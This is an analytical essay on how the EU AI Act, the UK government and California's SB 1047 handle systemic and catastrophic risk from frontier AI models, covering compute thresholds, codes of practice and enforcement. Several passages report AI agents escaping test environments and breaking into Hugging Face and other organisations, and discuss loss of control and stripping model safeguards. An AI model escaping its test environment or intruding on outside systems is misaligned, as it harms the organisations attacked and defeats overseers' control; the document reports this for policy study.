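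A recital imposes no duty, but a provider can hardly argue that nobody could foresee a harm the legislature listed there. The drafters had no data on how often such harms occur, and the list partly takes the place of that data. It doesn't rank the dangers or estimate the deaths or financial losses any of them could cause. The final entry comes closest to indicating scale, describing chain reactions that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

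### Classifying one model

Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a language model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. But the threshold applies to cumulative compute, which, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, includes activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The company will have an earlier model of the same size write 3 trillion tokens of training text, at about two operations per parameter per token, and will then fine-tune the new model on 1.25 trillion tokens. These steps add about 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to about 1.11 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

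| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Synthetic data | 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹²) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The company is therefore just over the threshold. The rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page now presumes that its model has high-impact capabilities, and any model that has them counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Training compute does not prove that a model is dangerous. Recital 111 calls it one of the relevant approximations of capability, and the presumption leaves the company to show that the approximation is wrong.

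According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the Lyon company settles its plan on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, before there is a model to test. It should report its estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A company whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute, because later training also counts.

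With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception. It can try to show, using forecast or actual benchmark results, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It has a decent case here, because the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP barely does. Alternatively, the company can concede that the model is among the most capable but argue that some specific characteristic keeps it from posing systemic risk. It can't point to its safeguards, however, because the Commission holds that a model with filters against weapons questions still poses the risk that the filters are there to reduce.

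The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the company's duties continue while officials consider the evidence. If they accept the company's case, the duties end when the company receives the decision. The company must notify them again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its training data and compute, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. This route is meant to catch dangerous models that are too small to reach the compute threshold. It depends on somebody noticing the model, and the scientific panel started late. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)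 reported in early August that the panel's 60 experts had recently held their first meeting.

A company that modifies someone else's model is usually exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Lyon model, that would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two and a half times what the company used for fine-tuning. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute, so someone who does this to a downloadable model would normally have no obligations to the Commission as a provider. The original provider has to anticipate the problem, and Recital 110 lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk.

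### Who can change the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. It would do this by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a fixed period. The Commission may also add benchmarks, so that classification depends less on compute.

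The Commission prepared for a change to the compute threshold but had not made one when enforcement began. The JRC (2025), its in-house research service, assembled a pool of experts who worked on how to classify models from September 2024 to June 2025. One of their six reports dealt with compute thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, and Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision. According to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), officials made the threshold review a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

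Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10²⁵. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt the Lyon company from the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated its model individually. Officials would also have to rely much more on their own ability to spot dangerous models below the threshold, using criteria they had just put off revising.

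### Four duties and no stopping point

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. There are exemptions from some of the documentation for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harmful things;
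- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

*Recital 114 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risks* (ai-act-law.eu) adds that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations, particularly before first releasing a model. The duty to assess risks also covers development, so it can apply before a product reaches any customer.

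Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Suppose the Lyon company's tests suggest that its model would make a grid attack slightly easier, and filters remove about half of that help. The company has assessed and mitigated the risk, but the article does not settle whether it may release the model with the other half remaining. The legislature could have set a limit if it had known the probability of an attack and the harm it would cause, but it left the question to the code of practice.

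### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The code is voluntary. Providers may use it to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards exist, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, one of the code's vice-chairs, was the lead author of the July 2023 paper that had suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible cut-off. The same small community that had helped bring a compute threshold to Brussels also helped decide what companies above that threshold must look for.

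Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
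- *Harmful manipulation*: a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

For these four risks, signatories to the code can't avoid an assessment by arguing that the risk is unforeseeable. A signatory that thinks loss of control is science fiction must still write scenarios for it, test for it and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, though it may conclude that the danger is negligible.

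The provider must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from a list of risk types, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes as covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The provider identifies the risks of these types that its model could pose, drawing on past incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. It then examines each risk's nature and sources. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the sources as capabilities, propensities and affordances, meaning what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, a model that can write malware is more dangerous if it can also run programs on the open internet. The provider then decides which of the risks it has identified are systemic.

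Samwald and colleagues address the lack of a track record by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data do not yet allow to be fully assessed. They also ask providers to extrapolate from trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. In cases of doubt, the guidance for reading the appendix on risks refers to the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. The drafters therefore kept both the precautionary approach and the language of expected harm, but did not explain what a provider should do when the two conflict.

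Each signatory then writes a safety framework. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The legislature did not supply probabilities, but companies can thus introduce them through their own forecasts.

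If the Lyon company signs the code and notifies the Commission on 15 March, it must confirm its framework by 12 April and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also complete the whole assessment before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. This sets a stopping point, which Article 55 lacks. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify. A rival with a stricter limit could therefore hold back its model while the Lyon company released one with the same estimated odds of a catastrophe.

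### What happened to discrimination

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, had a longer compulsory list of six systemic risks. It included the automation of AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination, which are not on the final list.

By March 2025 the list had shrunk to four. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those with systemic-risk models, and it no longer included numerical performance indicators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample company framework that draws mainly on this draft, and its summary lists the four risks that are compulsory today. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected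 that a code should not narrow a law they had passed.

The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to consider risks to fundamental rights when it lists possible systemic risks. But the code treats these risks less strictly than cyber offence, for which a signatory must develop scenarios, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. A signatory may list discrimination as a candidate, conclude that the risk isn't systemic in its model, and assess it no further.

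The definition in Article 3 offers an argument for removing bias from the list. A small model that ranks job applicants can be as biased as a large one, so bias is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced models, whereas expert help with a pathogen might be. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions discrimination. Smaller models can also help with some kinds of cyberattack, yet cyber offence stayed on the list. The drafters appear to have considered how much worse a harm becomes as models improve, which is sensible but not quite the Act's test.

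### Uncertainty written into law

Carey objects mainly that the concept of systemic risk institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it. In Carey's view, the category looks like regulatory action but leaves open whether the risks exist and how far they extend.

As a further consequence, Carey argues, private companies end up deciding what systemic risk consists of. Another is that, because the Act separates models from the systems that companies build on them, a product could turn a model's risk into actual harm yet avoid serious oversight, unless its use is on the high-risk list. Carey also objects that the Act grades AI systems by risk but classifies general-purpose models only as posing systemic risk or not, which abandons the proportionality that a risk-based law should have.

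The code, which the Commission published five weeks before Carey's article, addresses some of these objections. It binds only the companies that sign it, but they must examine the four specified risks. Samwald and colleagues also make the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk, so the requirements again vary somewhat among models above the threshold. Providers are also expected to consider the software into which others may build a model, as far as providers can reasonably foresee it.

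A more general reply to Carey is that the uncertainty existed before the Act. Exact figures for probability and damage would have made the statute clearer, but they would not have been based on better evidence. An open category also lets regulators take new evidence into account without a new law. Carey might answer that companies need to know what the law requires before they face a fine, which is hard to rebut in the case of acceptable risk. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing its view of some real frameworks, so that providers could see which justifications it accepts.

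### Speculative and present harms

The other objection concerns priorities. Employers' software has discriminated against job applicants, while no AI model had caused a mass-casualty attack when the experts wrote the code. A critic can fairly ask why a company must always analyse the risk of such an attack, but must analyse discrimination only if it decides that the risk is systemic.

One reply is that other laws already deal with the documented harm, so the code concentrates on risks they don't cover. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool can use equality and data-protection law, and the Act itself has strict rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. But no other EU law requires a developer to find out whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

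That reply became weaker in July 2026, when a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus became law and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was under negotiation, describes a delay from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 that would not affect the Commission's powers over model providers. For more than a year, the Act's protection against severe and mostly unprecedented harms is therefore in force without much of its protection against discrimination in hiring.

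The objection is strongest as a complaint about that imbalance, but it doesn't show that regulators should wait for victims before addressing the severe risks. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, said regulators could start with cyber risks but should not ignore biological risks and loss of control merely because there had been no visible "warning shot". By then an AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so "speculative" no longer described all four risks equally well. Officials also seem reluctant to choose between the two kinds of harm. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed the four specified risks and added "threats to fundamental rights" as a fifth.

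### Signatories and enforcement

According to Soares, the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral had opposed binding rules for models in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to severe risks. Meta has not signed, but it is still bound by Article 55 and has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

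During the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. It also promised to assume good faith and work with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. This period ended on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials may now demand information or access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €200 million, the Lyon company would face at most €15 million, since 3% would be only €6 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

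Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

The European Commission plans to start with technical "compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. This suits a field where the regulator still has much to learn from the companies it supervises, but outsiders may see little of how officials judge a framework. Civil-society groups and researchers urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", and Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

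Staffing may determine how much the AI Office can do beyond dialogue. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In a report cited by Lawfare, the organisation Pour Demain considers the planned resources inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The staff will have to judge whether a company has correctly assessed the chance of an unprecedented event, relying largely on the company's own evidence.

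## The United Kingdom's official risk estimates and its missing statute

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers before it had all the staff it wanted. Britain started with the expertise instead. By 2024 it had government scientists testing frontier models and a parliamentary estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe was, but at the end of November 2026 it still had no law placing duties on the companies that develop those models.

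### The 2023 papers and the Bletchley Declaration

In October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published several papers on the risks of advanced AI. In one, cited in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the government judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. In another, officials conceded that companies had little market incentive to build in safeguards and that no standard safety benchmarks existed. They also noted that some surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while other surveys found it unlikely.

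The hacking forecast included a date, so events could prove it wrong. The drafting record of the AI Act contains no comparable forecast.

The governments at the summit were less specific. They agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not define a catastrophe or estimate the chance of one, and the declaration has no legal force.

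### A scale for catastrophe

The Lords committee attempted both tasks. It heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence and looked three years ahead. Because the literature was inconsistent in its terms for risk, the committee used the severity scale of the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of emergencies that could affect the country.

| Level | Cost in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
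|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | tens of billions | over 1,000 | over 2,000 |
| Significant | billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Moderate | hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Limited | tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Minor | millions | 1–8 | 1–17 |

The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which by cost alone makes it "limited". The committee's financial threshold for a catastrophe, the top level, is £10 billion, more than a hundred times what WannaCry cost.

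The committee was less careful about how the columns combine. In its chapter on risk, it wrote that a catastrophe might involve over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, but in its conclusions it wrote "and". A grid attack that killed nobody but cost £12 billion would be a catastrophe only under the first wording. The difference hardly matters in a committee report, but in a statute it could decide whether a developer had any duties.

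### "Not likely within three years"

The committee expected the most immediate security risks to come from cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse imagery and disinformation. It expected models to make these cheaper and easier, with minor to moderate effects. One witness estimated that Russia's disinformation campaign against the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce similar material for $1,000.

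Catastrophes were "not likely within three years", though the committee would not rule them out as more capable models arrived and openly available ones spread. It described three plausible routes to one:

- A model could help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. Models could already identify pandemic-class pathogens and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm, but an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
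- AI agents could move around the internet semi-autonomously, break into systems and improve themselves as they went.
- A model built into the water, gas or electricity network could suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to find the fault. This route needs no attacker.

The committee based "not likely" on the balance of opinion in its evidence, not on accident statistics or a calculation. It cites Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the government's science department, among others, for this judgement. These witnesses knew a great deal about the models, but the committee warned that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or downplaying the risks.

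The committee also did not say what probabilities its terms stood for. It thought existential risks, meaning threats to human life worldwide, would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were "highly likely" not to within ten. If "highly likely" means 90%, the chance of such a disaster within a decade is one in ten, yet the committee described the chance as "remote".

The committee worried most that nobody would know if the estimate was going wrong. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that pandemics had well-understood warning indicators but that no one had agreed on any for AI catastrophes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that AI developers could not do this. The committee called the gap an "intelligence blind spot". It asked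 the government's new AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators.

### Advice in two directions

The committee thought the technology too new for extensive primary legislation aimed solely at large language models. It also thought the government had shifted too far towards high-stakes safety and that fears about existential risk were exaggerated. But it thought relying on voluntary promises for long would be naïve, and recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall. Parliament would presumably have had to legislate for those powers. The committee preferred to select models for testing by a changing combination of measures, such as size, compute, cost and capability, rather than by a single threshold.

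The government adopted the cautious part of this advice. In her reply as science secretary, Donelan (2024) agreed that it was too early for a statute on language models and said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks and whether the remedies worked. But she accepted that binding measures on the developers of the most capable systems would "ultimately be required", once the risk was better understood.

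Donelan set no test for when that would be. The missing warning indicators could have served as one, but she gave no date for them in her reply on risk. The committee had also asked the government to publish a register of AI risks. Donelan said officials were already running a register that covered catastrophic risks as well as bias, but she did not promise to publish it.

Her reply also contained an argument for acting sooner. The government's early findings were that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks from a model's training that they could neither fully understand nor reduce, while existing law made it hard to hold the developer to account.

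### The forecasts in late 2026

Evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that the government's hacking forecast held, but only narrowly. In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models connected to the internet.

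The Lords committee's three-year period runs until February 2027. The committee had noted research suggesting that agents able to carry out sophisticated attacks semi-autonomously did not yet exist. Much of that capability has since arrived, judging by the committee's description of the second route, and the institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also suggested this. But nobody has reported deaths from these intrusions, or losses anywhere near £10 billion.

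The estimate was still correct with about two months left, but it was easy to get right because "not likely, but cannot be ruled out" is consistent with either three quiet years or a disaster. The committee's complaint about warning indicators has held up better. An agent's first unplanned break-in at an outside company would be an obvious candidate for a list of such indicators, and if a list had been published, ministers would have had to explain in July what they proposed to do about the break-in.

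The position on harm may also be changing. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a committee of MPs at the end of November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued afterwards, describes an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work.

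### An institute that works by consent

The government announced the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the time of the Bletchley summit. According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, its functions were to test advanced systems, conduct basic safety research and exchange information. The institute aimed to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. By April 2024 it had £100 million and 30 technical experts. If too little was known to legislate, it made sense to start with a body that could find out more.

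The institute's access to models depends on promises from the companies that make them. In June 2023 the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would let the government examine models early. The Lords committee doubted that this arrangement would last, since the recent upheaval in OpenAI's leadership had shown that the people a government makes a deal with can suddenly change. Britain also had no testing agreement with any Chinese firm.

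The legal position had not changed by September 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* states that developers engage with the institute "on a voluntary basis and it has no statutory power". No British regulator can test an AI system before its release or block a release it considers too dangerous.

In practice, companies have cooperated widely. In an August 2026 interview reported in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. But the companies' consent did not guarantee access. In October, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government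 Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had previously blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. The British government's account, carried by WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), mentions only that the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government.

### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, contained a vaguer commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those companies.

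Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an article by an advocate of AI legislation, reports that neither a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 nor a consultation expected in late 2025 appeared. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to the Joint Committee's inquiry reported rumours that the consultation would slip into the new year. The same witness said the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have limited it almost entirely to harms that had not happened. In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham, who had by then replaced Keir Starmer.

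The delay is better documented than the reasons for it. A Labour supporter of the bill, writing in LabourList (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025), blamed "competing priorities". Narayan told Reuters that ministers cared more about safety outcomes than about any one mechanism, and would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped working. IBTimes UK links the government's light approach to its hopes for AI investment and growth. Donelan's argument from uncertainty implied that the wait would end when the evidence improved, but a wish to attract investment gives a government a reason to keep waiting.

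### Calls for a law in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator to enforce it. Its case rested largely on harms that people already suffer or could soon suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions they cannot challenge. It proposed heavier duties for riskier systems and models. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee's proposed prohibitions extended to developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. The Information Commissioner's Office saw less need for new law, telling the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation".

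The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a private member's bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but a developer could not easily tell in advance whether its next model would meet it. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that might go into such a system. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one had no government backing.

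The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. In their other statements that autumn, ministers proposed only changes to existing plans. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that Narayan said in a speech on 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims.

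Burnham used stronger language at the end of November, when he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. He promised to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20. At home he "asked" companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, and said that the government would pass the cyber bill. As Downing Street describes it, the bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, the grid's operator would have to report it, but the bill would not require the company whose model the attacker used to report anything.

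### What waiting preserved

The Lords committee gave historical examples of regulating too early and too late. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every motor car with a flag, which soon looked absurd. Seat belts date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

Waiting preserved some freedom. Parliament is not tied to an outdated compute threshold like the one the Commission is still deciding how to handle. A statute based on the committee's early 2024 estimates of near-term risks might have concentrated on fraud and disinformation and overlooked agents that leave their test environments. Britain's scientists were also examining unreleased models by agreement well before the EU's AI Office could demand access to any.

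However, most of that freedom was compatible with legal powers. Under the committee's proposal, the government could have required a test and stopped a release, while the institute kept revising what it tested and which models it covered. If the institute found that a new model would give an intruder real help in attacking the grid, and the developer disagreed, the scientists could warn the company and ministers. But no AI regulator in Britain has the power to hold the model back. In October Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but this was not legally binding.

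A statute would have let the British government refuse to admit a model that nobody in Britain had tested. But it would not have made Britain independent of the US government. If Washington forbids an American company to share a model, a British law can at most keep the model off the British market, and much of the harm would fall on British users.

Uncertainty was a reasonable ground for delay in 2024, when Donelan wanted understanding of the risks to mature before legislating. The government had set up an institute to provide that understanding, and by November 2026 the prime minister was warning of a tipping point after a briefing from it. It is hard to see what further evidence was needed to meet Donelan's condition.

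## California's SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

In 2024, while British ministers thought it too early to legislate, California's legislature passed a bill that would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Wiener and the committees had already rewritten it several times, and the drafts show how doubts about unprecedented harm can change the wording of a bill.

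### Where 10²⁶ came from

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's compute threshold, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP when trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

Wiener took the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government and share their safety test results. Wiener did not copy the order's much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

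Wiener also gave a technical argument, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The average performance of models rises predictably with training compute, and the largest models so far had used only about 10²⁵ FLOP. Testers had found no hazardous capabilities in those models but had seen "warning signs" that much larger ones might have them. Wiener concluded that developers should begin testing at 10²⁶.

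This is a reasonable case for testing models larger than any yet built, but it does not show that danger begins at ten times the existing scale instead of three or thirty. Wiener also conceded that performance on any single task is harder to predict than the average. Helping someone attack a power grid is a single task, so the trend in average performance gives little information about it.

The February draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set no minimum training cost for covered models. It also covered any model likely to match the benchmark results of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024, which would have included smaller, more efficient successors. The Judiciary Committee's staff found this test unclear because nobody had decided which benchmarks would count. By June, amendments had removed the test and added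 the $100 million minimum.

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, apart from adjustments for inflation. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that used to cost $100 million would cost $25 million. A developer could then train a model with three times that compute for $75 million, and the bill's requirements would not apply to it.

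Under SB 1047, a company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of so many modified copies. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth as many.

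Read literally, the final text of SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars would have fallen outside the definition. This looks like a drafting error, since the bill still required developers to protect their models against "unsafe post-training modifications" and explain how they tested for the risk.

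### Critical harm at $500 million

SB 1047 brought the term "critical harm" into American AI legislation. In the final text it covered four kinds of event that a covered model caused or "materially enabled":

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties;
- a model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for an attack, and the attack causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
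- a model acting with limited human oversight does as much harm through conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, meaning one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- another grave harm to public safety occurs that is of comparable severity.

The bill listed specific harms and added a catch-all category. In the February version, the second and third entries counted only damage in dollars, so an attack on hospital networks that killed hundreds but destroyed little property would have had to qualify under the fourth, the catch-all. The final version added mass casualties to the second and third entries without specifying a number of deaths.

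Neither the bill's findings nor the Judiciary Committee's analysis explains the $500 million figure. Damage of that size would be "moderate", two levels below a catastrophe, on the scale that the House of Lords committee used for Britain. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but called the figure "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to remove it. It objected on practical grounds that early tests could hardly measure such damage. A tester can find out whether a model spots flaws in grid software, but not whether the resulting blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million.

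The bill also had to separate harm caused by the model from harm that would have happened anyway. The February draft covered harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would not have been responsible for an attack that relied on a model's summary of a published manual on control systems, but might have been for one that relied on its instructions for exploiting an undiscovered flaw.

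### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In the February draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one. If it could, it made a "positive safety determination", certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Other developers needed safeguards and a "safety and security protocol" that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm.

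Trade associations said the bill created a catch-22, because a developer would have to train a model to test it but could not train it without first finding it safe. The Judiciary Committee's staff answered that the associations had misread the bill, which let developers train a model under safeguards without that finding. The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make the finding before training.

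The February draft defined what counted as a reasonably foreseeable risk, which the EU's drafters had not done. A risk qualified if the developer of a comparable model, a government body or a recognised testing organisation had identified it by the time of release. That would have given a court something to check, though it would have excused the first company to meet a new danger. The final text did not include the definition.

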